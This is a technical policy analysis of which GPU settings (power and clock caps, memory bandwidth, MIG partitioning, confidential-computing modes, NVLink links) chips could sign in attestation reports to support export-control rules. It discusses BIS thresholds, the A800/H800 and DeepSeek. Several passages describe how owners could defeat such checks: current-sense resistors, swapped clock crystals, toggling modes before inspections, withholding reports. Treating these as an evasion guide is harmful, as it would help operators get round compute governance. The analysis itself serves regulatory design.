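The sudden drop probably comes from power that a cap can't reduce. Ujeniya and colleagues saw no change in the memory clock under any cap, and an H200's memory alone can draw about 220 watts. When they capped an H200 at 200 watts and ran a benchmark that mainly moves data, the firmware slowed the compute units to 345 MHz, but the GPU still drew about 250 watts. An accurate signed report of the 200-watt limit would therefore have understated the GPU's power draw.

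Power caps work better on other chips. In *Benchmark-based Study of CPU/GPU Power-Related Features through JAX and TensorFlow* (2025), an A100 with a 100-watt cap drew close to 100 watts.

None of these experiments measured a large training run across many GPUs. The GPUs in such a run spend part of each step waiting for data from one another, and capping their power wouldn't necessarily lengthen that wait. I expect a cap to slow the run somewhat less than it slows pure matrix arithmetic, unless one badly cooled GPU slows down and holds up all the others.

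### Who can change the limits

NVIDIA's datasheet describes the H100's 700-watt power limit as configurable. Anyone with administrator rights on the host can change the limit with NVIDIA's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, or through the programming library behind it. The change takes effect while a job is running. The default limit returns when the machine restarts or the driver unloads, unless a start-up script reapplies the new one. A similar command restricts the compute clock to a chosen range. On many servers, the management controller, a small separate computer on the board, can also change the power limit without involving the operating system.

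These permissions stop an ordinary user from slowing down someone else's job. They don't restrain the owner, who decides who the administrators are.

The firmware rejects power limits outside a fixed range, which restrains the owner a little. On the H100 and H200 that range is 200 to 700 watts, the same range Ujeniya and colleagues tested. *GROMACS Unplugged* (2025) lists the ranges for four other NVIDIA GPUs. Older cards also have adjustable limits. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) includes training tests under power caps on workstation and gaming cards going back five generations.

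Power limits may change more often in future. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* notes that the H100 and Intel's Gaudi 2 support caps only on individual chips, and recommends a shared cap for a whole rack so that a busy chip could use power that an idle one doesn't need. Under a shared cap, each chip's limit might change many times an hour without an administrator's involvement.

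### The current limit and the firmware's maximum

If NVIDIA added one entry about speed to its GPUs' signed report, the current clock would be a poor choice. Pedersen and colleagues found that it can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second, even during one steady task, and that the GPU reports only its value at one instant. A verifier who received one reading an hour would learn almost nothing about how fast the GPU ran during that hour.

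The current limit is steadier, but the owner can lower it just before a report and raise it again afterwards. Attesting the limit would mainly help someone who already trusts the owner, such as a cloud customer who wants to know why a rented GPU is slow.

The firmware's maximum is a much better candidate for attestation, because an owner can't raise it without changing the signed hashes. The maximum power limit is probably stored in the VBIOS, in which case today's attestation reports already cover it indirectly. But an H100's maximum is also its default, so a signed "700 watts" would add no information beyond the product name. Attesting the maximum would be informative only if NVIDIA released firmware with a lower maximum for some customers and prevented them from reinstalling an older version with the higher one.

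A maximum clock speed is more useful than a maximum wattage because it sets a ceiling on computing performance. If an H100's matrix hardware can't exceed 915 MHz, half its normal maximum, its peak is 495 trillion operations per second whatever the owner runs. A power limit can't be converted into a peak this way. A treaty that cut power limits by 29% to remove the same share of training capacity might remove only 17%, judging by the matrix test, and owners could recover some of that with more efficient software.

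Power limits also depend on sensors outside the chip. Enthusiasts who want more speed from gaming cards sometimes solder an extra resistor across the part of the board that measures current, so the GPU registers less power than it draws. A data-centre operator could try the same, and the signatures on the chip's attestations would all remain valid. Clock limits have a similar weakness, because a GPU usually derives its frequencies from a crystal on the board. If the operator swapped in a faster crystal, a chip that measured its clock at 915 MHz would be running faster than that. A chip could detect the swap by comparing the crystal with a second time source, though a skilled enough owner might alter both.

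The best single entry would therefore be the maximum matrix clock, reported as a raw number in megahertz that a verifier could check against a ceiling.

### A half-speed cap and the November threshold

Under the November 2026 rule, 758 H200s are enough to cross the threshold of 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. If BIS accepted a cap that halved the clock, each H200 would count for 7,916 instead of 15,832, and the number would double:

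$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{7{,}916} \approx 1{,}515.9$$

So 1,515 chips would stay under the threshold, and the 1,516th would cross it.

Some operators would have a reason to ask for this. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that were already providing this much computing power before the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator that leases 1,200 H200s to a company in Beijing would have to apply or withdraw at least 443 of them, and slowing down all 1,200 would be far less disruptive.

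An ordinary clock cap wouldn't lower the count, because TPP uses the theoretical peak. There is a stronger argument that a fused cap would, because it would make the chip a different product, much as the H20 is different from the H100. But few operators would permanently halve the speed of a GPU that costs tens of thousands of dollars when it could later serve a customer the rule doesn't cover.

A lock in firmware would keep that option open, and it would have to be strong. At full speed, 1,515 H200s have an aggregate TPP of nearly 24 million, twice the threshold, so a single successful bypass would be worth as much as 758 smuggled GPUs. At a minimum:

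- The chip itself would have to enforce the maximum clock, and reject any request from the host to exceed it.
- Rollback protection would have to block every earlier firmware release that lacks the cap.
- Each GPU would have to sign the maximum together with its unique identifier, so that BIS could count the capped chips.
- Only the manufacturer could lift the cap, and doing so would have to leave a record that survives restarts.

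So far NVIDIA's GPUs have signed firmware and unique identifiers, but not the signed maximum or the lasting record.

Even a perfect lock on clock speed wouldn't slow the memory. The 1,515 half-speed chips would have the same peak arithmetic speed as 757.5 ordinary ones, but twice the memory and twice the memory bandwidth. A Chinese company that wanted to serve a chatbot, rather than train one, might get nearly twice as much out of its allowance. BIS would probably want a limit on memory bandwidth as well before it agreed to such a concession.

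### Memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is also a product:

$$B = \frac{\text{bus width in bits} \times \text{bits per second on each wire}}{8}$$

The bus width is the number of data wires between the chip and its memory, and dividing by 8 turns bits into bytes. Each wire carries two bits per cycle of the memory clock. NVIDIA's figures for the A100, a 5,120-bit bus and a 1,215 MHz memory clock, give

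$$\frac{5{,}120 \times 2 \times (1.215 \times 10^{9})}{8} \approx 1.555 \times 10^{12}$$

bytes per second, or 1,555 GB/s, which is exactly what NVIDIA lists.

For the H200, with a 6,144-bit bus and the 3,201 MHz that Ujeniya and colleagues recorded, the formula gives 4,917 GB/s. NVIDIA advertises 4,800. Working backwards from the advertised figures shows how close each of BIS's two example chips is to the January rule's limit of 6,500 GB/s:

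| | H200 | MI325X |
|---|---|---|
| Bus width, bits | 6,144 | 8,192 |
| Billion bits per second on each wire | 6.25 | 5.86 |
| Bandwidth, GB/s | 4,800 | 6,000 |
| Share of the limit | 74% | 92% |
| Wire speed that would reach the limit | 8.46 | 6.35 |

The MI325X would reach the limit if each memory wire ran only 8% faster. Its type of memory can run faster than that, since AMD gets 8,000 GB/s from the same number of wires in its next model, the MI350X. It is less certain that the MI325X's own circuits could handle the higher speed. The chip's maximum compute and memory clocks are therefore both close to a legal limit.

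It is unclear whether BIS would count the actual speed of memory that runs below its capability, or the speed it could reach. The rule's introduction slightly supports counting the actual speed, because in it BIS asks applicants to certify that the items "operate below the performance criteria". If BIS does count the actual speed, a manufacturer could qualify a faster chip by lowering its memory clock in firmware, and the maximum memory clock would become well worth signing.

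### Why memory matters more for running models

To generate one token for one user, a chip has to read all the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each occupies 70 GB. An H200 can read that about 69 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so those are their maximum speeds in tokens per second, even though both chips have the same peak arithmetic speed. Power caps had so little effect on text generation in the experiments because the memory clock stayed the same.

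Memory capacity determines how many chips a model needs. The H200 has 141 GB and the MI325X has 256 GB, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The standard H100 has 80 GB. A model with 405 billion parameters at one byte each would need at least six H100s, three H200s or two MI325Xs just to hold its weights.

Training needs more memory, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A 70-billion-parameter model then takes 1,120 GB before counting intermediate results, which would fill 14 H100s or eight H200s. But a developer training a model of this size normally uses hundreds or thousands of chips for speed, so it has plenty of memory in total.

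### Which parts of the memory are fixed

High-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor, in stacks with 1,024 data wires each. The manufacturer fixes the number of stacks when it assembles the package, which also fixes the memory's capacity and bus width. The standard H100 has five working stacks, so its bus is 5,120 bits wide. Adding a sixth later would require rebuilding the package, which almost no owner could do.

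Gaming cards are easier to alter because their memory chips sit on the board. Chinese workshops have moved RTX 4090 processors to new boards with room for more memory chips, then sold the cards with 48 GB of memory instead of 24 GB. A gaming card's product name is therefore weak evidence of its memory capacity.

Two memory settings, error correction and row replacement, hardly matter. Error correction uses some ordinary memory on certain GPUs, but the H100 stores its correction bits in a separate region, so turning it off frees no ordinary memory. The H100 can also replace faulty memory rows with spare ones when it starts, which leaves the total unchanged.

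An administrator can restrict the memory clock, but only to speeds that the firmware offers, and no boost mechanism takes it above its rated speed. A verifier who knows the exact model of a data-centre GPU therefore also knows its memory capacity, its bus width and normally its bandwidth. A signed maximum memory clock would add information only if the manufacturer had slowed the chip's memory to meet a rule.

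## Partitioning and confidential-computing modes

An owner can also partition a GPU, which makes it look like several smaller ones, or turn on confidential-computing mode, which stops the host computer from accessing the GPU's memory. Both modes make it harder for chips to work together, so either could be mistaken for a limit on training. Confidential-computing mode also largely determines whether an owner can get a signed report from an NVIDIA GPU.

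### How NVIDIA and AMD divide a chip

NVIDIA's partitioning feature, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), lets a cloud company rent one GPU to several customers without their jobs slowing each other down. It first appeared on the A100, and NVIDIA now offers it on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin.

NVIDIA (2025) explains in its user guide that the feature treats a large GPU as eight slices of memory and seven slices of compute units. An administrator combines them into instances by choosing from a list of profiles. Each instance has its own compute units, its own share of the cache and its own path to memory. An H200 offers these main profiles:

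| Profile | Share of memory | Share of compute units | Most instances per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.18gb | 1/8 | 1/7 | 7 |
| 1g.35gb | 1/4 | 1/7 | 4 |
| 2g.35gb | 1/4 | 2/7 | 3 |
| 3g.71gb | 1/2 | 3/7 | 2 |
| 4g.71gb | 1/2 | 4/7 | 1 |
| 7g.141gb | All | All | 1 |

A memory slice includes bandwidth as well as capacity, so the smallest instance gets about

$$\frac{141}{8} \approx 17.6 \text{ GB} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4{,}800}{8} = 600 \text{ GB/s}$$

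It can hold an 8-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter and generate up to 75 tokens per second for one user. Training takes 16 bytes per parameter, so a 1.1-billion-parameter model would fill the memory before counting intermediate results.

The last profile gives a single instance the whole chip. A signed report containing only "MIG enabled" would therefore reveal almost nothing about capacity, so it would also have to list the instances. On the A100, MIG itself slightly reduces capacity, because even the largest instance has only 98 of the chip's 108 compute units.

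AMD's partitioning follows the physical layout of its chips. The MI325X has eight compute dies with 38 compute units each. Software normally sees them as one GPU, but an administrator can switch to a mode in which each die appears as a separate GPU. An equal share of memory capacity and bandwidth would be 32 GB and 750 GB/s per die. All 304 compute units stay in use, so the chip as a whole loses no arithmetic speed.

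### Can partitioned chips join a large training run?

NVIDIA wrote in an early post about MIG mode that it "does not support multi-GPU or multi-node training", because GPUs in this mode can't exchange data directly. If that were strictly true, a locked partition would strongly limit training.

The direct links between GPUs do stay unavailable with MIG. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations*, instances can exchange data directly with driver R570 only if they are on the same GPU. MIG also doesn't support NCCL, the library that most training software uses to combine results across NVIDIA GPUs. AWS therefore tells its customers to use whole GPUs for tensor-parallel training, which splits each layer of a model across several chips.

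MIG instances can still communicate over the network. MIG supports GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *A100 MIG inter-instance communication* concludes that distributed training could work this way but would be much less efficient. The developer would also have to replace NCCL with other communication software.

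A rough calculation shows how much less efficient it might be. Suppose a developer spreads a 70-billion-parameter model over many H200s, each with a network card that receives 50 GB/s. In each training step, every worker needs the full set of weights twice and exchanges one full set of gradients. At two bytes per parameter, each set is 140 GB, so the total is 420 GB. Suppose also that the arithmetic takes 30 seconds per step and doesn't overlap with the exchange.

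| Configuration | Data through each network card | Wait | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mode, with eight GPUs sharing each server's traffic | 52.5 GB | 1 s | 31 s |
| MIG, one instance per GPU | 420 GB | 8 s | 38 s |
| MIG, seven instances per GPU | 2,940 GB | 59 s | 89 s |

A training run is fastest in ordinary mode because the eight GPUs in a server can each fetch an eighth of the data and pass it to the others over their direct links, which adds little time. With seven small instances per GPU, the run keeps about 35% of its normal speed. With one large instance per GPU, it keeps about 80%, and exchanging data during the arithmetic could recover most of the lost speed. Partitioned chips can therefore contribute to large training runs, with a slowdown that ranges from mild to severe depending on how they are partitioned.

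### How long a partition lasts

On an A100, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) mode survives a reboot because the board stores the setting. On Hopper and later GPUs, it lasts only while the driver is loaded, so reloading the driver or rebooting turns it off. On all of these GPUs, a reboot removes the instances, although a start-up script can recreate them.

An administrator can also easily turn the mode off on purpose. NVIDIA's instructions for its GB300 are to stop the jobs, delete the instances, and run one command.

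An owner can't change the mode while a job is running, so they would have to pause training to restore a partition for an inspection. If that took ten minutes and the regulator checked once a day, the owner would lose 0.7% of the chip's time, a small loss compared with gaining seven times the compute. The switch also wouldn't appear in any of NVIDIA's GPU claims.

Export classification doesn't depend on the mode either, because the rules calculate TPP for the whole chip. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832 however its owner partitions it. If the rules calculated TPP for each instance instead, a seventh of an H200 would have a TPP of about 2,262 and a performance density of 2.8 over the whole die. Those values fall outside entry 3A090, so any owner could remove the chip from the entry by running a command to partition it.

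The November 2026 rule for data centres leaves it unclear whether BIS would count whole chips or instances when a customer rents only part of each chip. Suppose a company from Beijing rents one small instance on each of 758 H200s, which gives it the computing power of about 108 whole chips. If BIS counts every chip the company can access, the operator has crossed the threshold. If BIS counts by instance, the company could rent 5,305 before the operator crossed it. The definition of TPP favours counting whole chips. An operator can mostly avoid the question by putting the same customer's instances together, which in this example would take 109 GPUs.

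### The confidential-computing modes

The host can't read the memory of a confidential virtual machine, and the confidential-computing modes extend this protection to the GPU. In "passthrough", one virtual machine gets exclusive use of a whole physical GPU.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the main modes. "On" can mean any of the last three in this table:

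| Mode | GPUs per virtual machine | Traffic between processor and GPU | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Any number | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |
| Development | Depends on the set-up | Encrypted | Depends on the set-up |
| Single-GPU passthrough | 1 | Encrypted | No direct traffic |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper) | 8, with four switches | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Multi-GPU passthrough (Blackwell) | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

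The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the processor encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer, where the host can see only the encrypted form. The GPU copies the data into its own protected memory and decrypts it there. Results come back the same way.

Full protection also turns off the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. Devtools mode, which fails attestation, keeps the encrypted paths but turns the counters back on so that engineers can find out why a program is slow. As a result, it doesn't protect secrets properly.

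Protected PCIe leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted for speed. Blackwell has dedicated hardware for encrypting these links, but NVIDIA's software support came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA allowed only one B200 per confidential virtual machine. A user later confirmed on the developer forum, in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s worked together over encrypted links. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-container system list multi-GPU configurations of the B200, and a later version adds the B300.

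### What the protection costs

Confidential-computing mode barely slows the GPU's own arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a B300 with the mode on ran matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed. But transfers from the CPU to the GPU slowed from 55 GB/s to 11 GB/s, and each small transfer had a fixed delay.

Software for running language models can slow down considerably because it makes many small transfers. Yin and Wang report throughput losses of 13% to 27%. Much of the loss came from software designed to overlap transfers, which the protected path handles one at a time. On one model, changing a single scheduling option cut the loss from 21% to 9%.

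Better software reduces the performance loss more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses of 34% to 39% on one B200 with an unpatched program, but only 1% to 3% in well-configured tests. NVIDIA's post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0% to 7.5% in the company's own test on B300s. These average just under 4%, so the "98% of performance" in the post's subtitle is a slight overstatement.

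Training on several GPUs has a different overhead, because the chips have to encrypt everything they send one another. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s. Each step took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without, an increase of 13%. A model of a different design took 11% longer. With 8-bit arithmetic, the increase for the first model rose to 24%, because faster arithmetic makes communication a larger part of each step. A 13% increase would extend a 90-day run to about 102 days.

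### Training across servers

Those tests used a single server, but large runs use hundreds or thousands. Confidential-computing mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data for another server has to leave the GPU through the encrypted path to the processor, cross the network and enter the next GPU the same way. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure transfers between servers.

The 70-billion-parameter example gives a rough estimate of the slowdown on Hopper. Yin and Wang measured about 10 GB/s in each direction between the processor and a protected H200. In single-GPU mode, each chip would have to move all 420 GB through that path, which would take 42 seconds and lengthen a step from 31 seconds to 72. In Protected PCIe mode, the eight GPUs could still split the transfer using their direct links, so each would move 52.5 GB through the processor path and wait about 5 seconds, and the run would lose 12% of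 its speed.

The single-GPU figure could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. With the direct links turned off, Yin and Wang saw NCCL fall back to a connection of about 10 MB/s, which would make the exchange take nearly 12 hours. But they also reached 34 GB/s into a B300 by running several processes at once, which would cut it to 12 seconds. A determined developer would presumably get much closer to 12 seconds than to 12 hours, so this mode makes training much less convenient but is a poor hard limit on it.

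The penalty may also shrink with newer hardware. The TDISP standard lets a virtual machine bring devices inside its protected boundary, which removes the need for bounce buffers. If both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, Asad and Grunseid expect direct network transfers to become possible again. TDISP wasn't yet available on the system they tested.

### A chip in ordinary mode may give no report

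The most serious problem for governance is that NVIDIA has offered GPU attestation as part of confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Attestation* lists a confidential virtual machine, a GPU that supports the feature and a suitable driver among the prerequisites. Most developers have good reason to train in ordinary mode, and those that do may have no supported way to get a signed report, even if they want to cooperate.

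Blackwell hasn't clearly changed this. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same process as for Hopper, and as of June 2026 Intel's verifier covers NVIDIA's "confidential-computing GPUs". Some Blackwell products don't support confidential computing, including the GB10 chip in NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer, according to *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. NVIDIA now advertises attestation for anything "from a single GPU to a global fleet", but still presents it as an enhancement to confidential computing.

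NVIDIA's separate attestation scheme for devices such as network cards may offer another route. It doesn't depend on a GPU's mode, and its version 3.0 also refers to compute trays, the parts of a rack that hold the GPUs. It is unclear whether a GPU in one of these trays would sign its measurements with confidential computing off. This is equally unclear for Rubin.

The cryptography doesn't seem to require the restriction. The signing key is in the chip whatever mode it runs in, and signing a report doesn't require encrypting the customer's work. NVIDIA could probably offer reports in ordinary mode through new firmware and drivers. These reports would be good evidence of a chip's identity and firmware, but weaker evidence of its settings, because the host can access many more control registers in that mode.

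Until then, a regulator could ask owners to switch the mode on for each check. According to Lenovo's guide for Hopper servers, an administrator does this with a command and a reset. If a check took an hour a month, it would use 0.14% of the chip's time, far less than running protected all year. The report would show that the owner still had the chip, which helps against smuggling, but it would contain nothing about the other 719 hours of the month. The regulator also couldn't run surprise location checks, since a chip in the middle of a training run would have to stop work to sign a reply.

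### Privacy for a customer, capacity for a regulator

A customer has enough reason to send confidential data to a GPU if it knows that the hardware is genuine, the firmware is approved and the GPU is in a mode that keeps the host out. The customer can measure the GPU's speed for itself and will complain if the GPU is slow.

A regulator learns the same facts, but they are of limited use to it because the mode doesn't reveal how many other chips the owner has, how fast they run or what they are training. If the owner is also the customer, the protection hides its work from everyone else. An inspector may find it harder to tell whether a protected GPU is training a model, because the performance counters are off and the server's management controller is limited to basic health readings.

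Missing reports also matter differently to customers and regulators. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial of service from the threats the design addresses. This is reasonable for privacy, because if the host blocks a report, the customer withholds its data and loses only time. For a regulator, blocking the report may be the whole attack, because an owner can hide a chip that way. A governance rule would have to treat a missing report from a registered chip as a violation until the owner explained it.

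NVIDIA's reference configuration for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, doesn't support MIG partitioning with confidential computing on. A verifier that knows a machine follows that configuration with confidential computing on can therefore infer that the GPU isn't partitioned, without a separate entry for partitioning.

The confidential mode is also easier to bind than most settings. NVIDIA's verifier code already reads a flag that distinguishes the modes, and changing the mode requires a reset. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a reset destroys the keys protecting the GPU's memory. A verifier could therefore place a secret in that memory and later ask for proof that it is still there. If it is, the GPU has stayed in the same mode throughout, provided that approved software in the virtual machine kept the owner from copying the secret elsewhere.

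## Interconnect settings

Partitioning and confidential-computing mode slow a training run mainly by hindering traffic between chips. A manufacturer can also limit that traffic directly by selling chips with slower links. NVIDIA did this for the Chinese market from 2022, so there is some practical experience of how well this limit works.

### Why training needs fast links

The 90-day run on 758 H200s in the earlier example would take a single chip about 187 years. Developers therefore split the work across many chips, which have to exchange gradients and activations. Each chip uses its own share of the training text to compute gradients, which are corrections to the model's weights. Activations are the intermediate results that one part of the model passes to the next. Chips usually combine gradients once per training step but may exchange activations hundreds of times per step.

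NVIDIA's NVLink connects GPUs directly to each other inside a server. An H100 has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, or 450 GB/s each way. Between servers, data goes through network cards, and a typical 400-gigabit card carries 50 GB/s each way.

Activations put the most strain on NVLink under tensor parallelism, where several GPUs share each layer. Suppose eight GPUs train a 70-billion-parameter model that has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers. For a text of 8,192 tokens, at two bytes per number, one set of activations takes up 0.134 GB. Each GPU has only a partial result, so the eight have to add theirs together and share the sum. They normally do this by passing pieces around a ring, once to add them up and once to distribute the total, and each GPU sends

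$$2 \times \frac{8-1}{8} \times 0.134 \approx 0.235 \text{ GB}$$

Standard tensor parallelism repeats this four times per layer, or 320 times for the whole text, for a total of about 75 GB. The arithmetic takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 0.72 seconds in total if the GPUs run at 60% of their peak while calculating.

| | 900 GB/s links | 400 GB/s links |
|---|---|---|
| Usable each way | 450 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
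| Exchanging activations | 0.17 s | 0.38 s |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 s | 0.72 s |
| Total, one after the other | 0.89 s | 1.10 s |
| Total, exchange fully hidden | 0.72 s | 0.72 s |

With no overlap, the slower links make the job take 23% longer. But software can split the work into two batches and calculate one while the other's data is in transit. If *A* is the arithmetic time and *X* the exchange time, perfect overlap shortens the total from *A* + *X* to the larger of the two. Here the arithmetic takes longer than the exchange at either link speed, so the slower links add no time. Real programs fall in between. If the software hides half of the exchange, the slower links make the job take 13% longer.

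A developer can also avoid most of the traffic by using pipeline parallelism. Each GPU holds ten consecutive layers and passes activations only to its neighbours, so it sends at most 0.27 GB instead of 75 GB. But GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. With 64 batches going through eight GPUs, they are idle for 7/71 of the time, or about 10%.

The time spent exchanging gradients matters less at these speeds. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter run with 30 seconds of arithmetic per step, exchanging weights and gradients inside the server over the slower links would add about one second per step.

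### The A800 and H800

Under the October 2022 export rule, entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it met thresholds for both interconnect bandwidth and computing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the bandwidth threshold at 600 GB/s, summed over all the chip's inputs and outputs except those to memory, and applied it to chips that "have or are programmable to have" that rate. The computing threshold was a score of 4,800, calculated in much the same way as today's TPP.

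NVIDIA's A100 had 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. NVIDIA could have taken the A100 out of the entry by disabling five of its 108 compute units, which would have lowered the score to 4,761, but it slowed the links instead. For the H100, which scored 15,832, avoiding the entry without slowing the links would have required cutting its arithmetic performance by about 70%.

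The new version of the A100 appeared within weeks. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported for Reuters that Chinese sellers were advertising a chip called the A800 with a transfer rate of 400 GB/s. NVIDIA said production had begun in the third quarter, and it had disclosed the restriction on the A100 only in late August. As with the H20, this left no time to design a new chip, and an analyst told Lee that the A800 looked like a repackaged A100. An A100 has twelve NVLink connections of 50 GB/s each, so eight of them would carry 400 GB/s.

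NVIDIA told Lee that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". In AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, a spokesperson said the hardware ensured this. Because the rule included the phrase "programmable to have", a chip with twelve working links would still have reached the threshold even if its driver used only eight. In effect, BIS required a locked setting, several years before anyone proposed attesting one. It is less clear how the rule would have treated a limit in signed firmware that only NVIDIA could lift. NVIDIA's reference to hardware suggests fuses, but neither statement describes the mechanism.

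A BIS technical note told exporters to use the highest transfer rate that the manufacturer claimed "in a manual or brochure", and BIS did not ask for evidence from the chip itself. A signed count of permanently enabled links would have been much better evidence that nobody could reprogram the A800.

NVIDIA later made a similar cut to the H100, reducing its NVLink bandwidth from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s, and called the result the H800. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reported that NVIDIA had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, and that they performed almost identically to the originals in real AI applications. Lee's analyst had expected a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. Both could be right if existing software ran worse on the modified chips and developers then rewrote it.

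The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the link threshold in October 2023, after learning that "certain additional" chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the ones it already controlled. BIS didn't name the A800 or H800 in that passage, but CSET connects it to the chips that NVIDIA had designed to avoid the threshold. The new criteria covered both chips. Since then, interconnect bandwidth has only had to be disclosed, as in the January 2026 rule for China.

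### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

The best account of how slower links affect training in practice comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) describes the cut in NVLink bandwidth as significant and explains how DeepSeek designed both the model and the training software around it.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when training V3 because it was inefficient on the H800's slower links. It used pipeline parallelism instead, scheduled with DualPipe, which overlaps communication with arithmetic and reduces the time chips sit idle.

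DeepSeek also changed the model. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few specialised sub-networks, or experts, instead of through the whole model. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts. In the set-up that Zhao and colleagues describe, the experts are spread over eight servers, so in the worst case a token would have to cross the network to all eight. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and sent only one copy to each server, where NVLink carried it to the right GPUs. This halved the worst-case network traffic.

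Sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers halved that part of the traffic again. Zhao and colleagues also tested a more accurate compressed format, but left it out because converting to and from it could add 50% to 100% to the communication overhead.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek set aside 20 of each H800's 132 compute units, or 15%, for communication. Some of those units handled traffic between servers, which an H100 cluster would have too, so 15% probably overstates the computing power lost to the slower NVLink. But the figure doesn't include the engineers' time or any performance the model lost from restricted routing.

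Even after the cut, DeepSeek got about 160 GB/s each way from the H800's NVLink, compared with about 40 GB/s from each network card. Zhao and colleagues say that eight 400-gigabit cards per server helped compensate for the cut, but NVIDIA's own H100 servers also have eight such cards. A limit that leaves NVLink four times as fast as the network is fairly mild for training across hundreds of servers.

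DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so nobody can tell from these figures exactly how much the slower links held it back. They didn't stop it from training a leading model, and the number of chips may have been a greater constraint. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the total to just over two thousand.

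### Attesting a limit that software can work around

If NVIDIA's description was accurate, owners could not change the A800's link limit, and a signed report from the chip that eight links were enabled would have been true. The policy still failed, because the number of links was a poor guide to how much training the chip could do.

Unlike a locked clock speed, a limit on link bandwidth doesn't set a firm ceiling on performance. In the worked example, cutting link bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s reduces training speed by 0 to 19%, depending on the software.

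A lower limit would have more effect, but it is hard to say how low it should be. With tensor parallelism and perfect overlap, the example needs about 104 GB/s each way, roughly half of what an H800 has, to keep the exchange from taking longer than the arithmetic. With pipeline parallelism, the same model on the same chips needs only 0.37 GB/s, a difference of a factor of 280. A limit of 50 GB/s would stop the tensor-parallel arrangement from running efficiently but barely affect the pipeline-parallel one, and the owner can switch between them without changing any setting on the chip.

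Slow links can do more harm to a company that runs a model than to one that trains it. Zhao and colleagues estimate the fastest speed at which DeepSeek-V3 could generate text for one user if communication were the only constraint. Each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes to nine experts (eight chosen ones and one shared by all tokens), and each trip out and back takes three bytes for each of about 7,000 numbers. Over a 50 GB/s network card, the time per layer is

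$$\frac{3 \times 32 \times 9 \times 7{,}000}{50 \times 10^{9}} \approx 121 \text{ microseconds}$$

The software alternates between two batches, which doubles the communication time per layer. The model has 61 layers, so each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 67 tokens per second. With links that carry 900 GB/s each way, as in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second, though Zhao and colleagues stress that this figure is purely theoretical. A token has to go through the layers in order, so software can hide far less of the delay than it can in training.

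This is nearly the opposite of what a regulator whose main aim is to limit training would want, but it could still suit one who wants to slow reinforcement learning.

### What a chip could sign about its links

| Fact | Where the chip gets it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of direct links enabled | Fuses, or a register that firmware sets | What is at the other end |
| Maximum speed of each link | Firmware or fuses | The speed in use now |
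| Identity of attached switches | The switches, over the links | Other chips behind the switches |
| Width and speed of the PCIe port | The port itself | Which devices send data through it |
| State of network ports | The ports, if the chip has its own | Ports on separate network cards |

PCIe is the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of the server. A GPU can check its own PCIe port, and NVIDIA's mining limiter for the RTX 3060 already took the width of that connection into account. Intel's Gaudi accelerators have built-in network ports and could report on them too. An H100 uses separate network cards, and those cards' signed configuration hashes may not cover port speed.

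The number of enabled links, meaning links the hardware permits, would be the easiest interconnect setting to sign and the hardest to fake. A count of links in use would be much weaker evidence, because an owner could change it between reports.

Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's GPU claims has one optional entry about links, which version 2.0 lacks. NVIDIA defines it as a list of the "unique physical data interfaces" from the GPU to its NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic within a server or rack. An eight-GPU Hopper server has four NVSwitches. If eight GPUs list the same switches, a verifier has good evidence that they are in the same server, and an owner would find it harder to answer the verifier with a compliant GPU from somewhere else.

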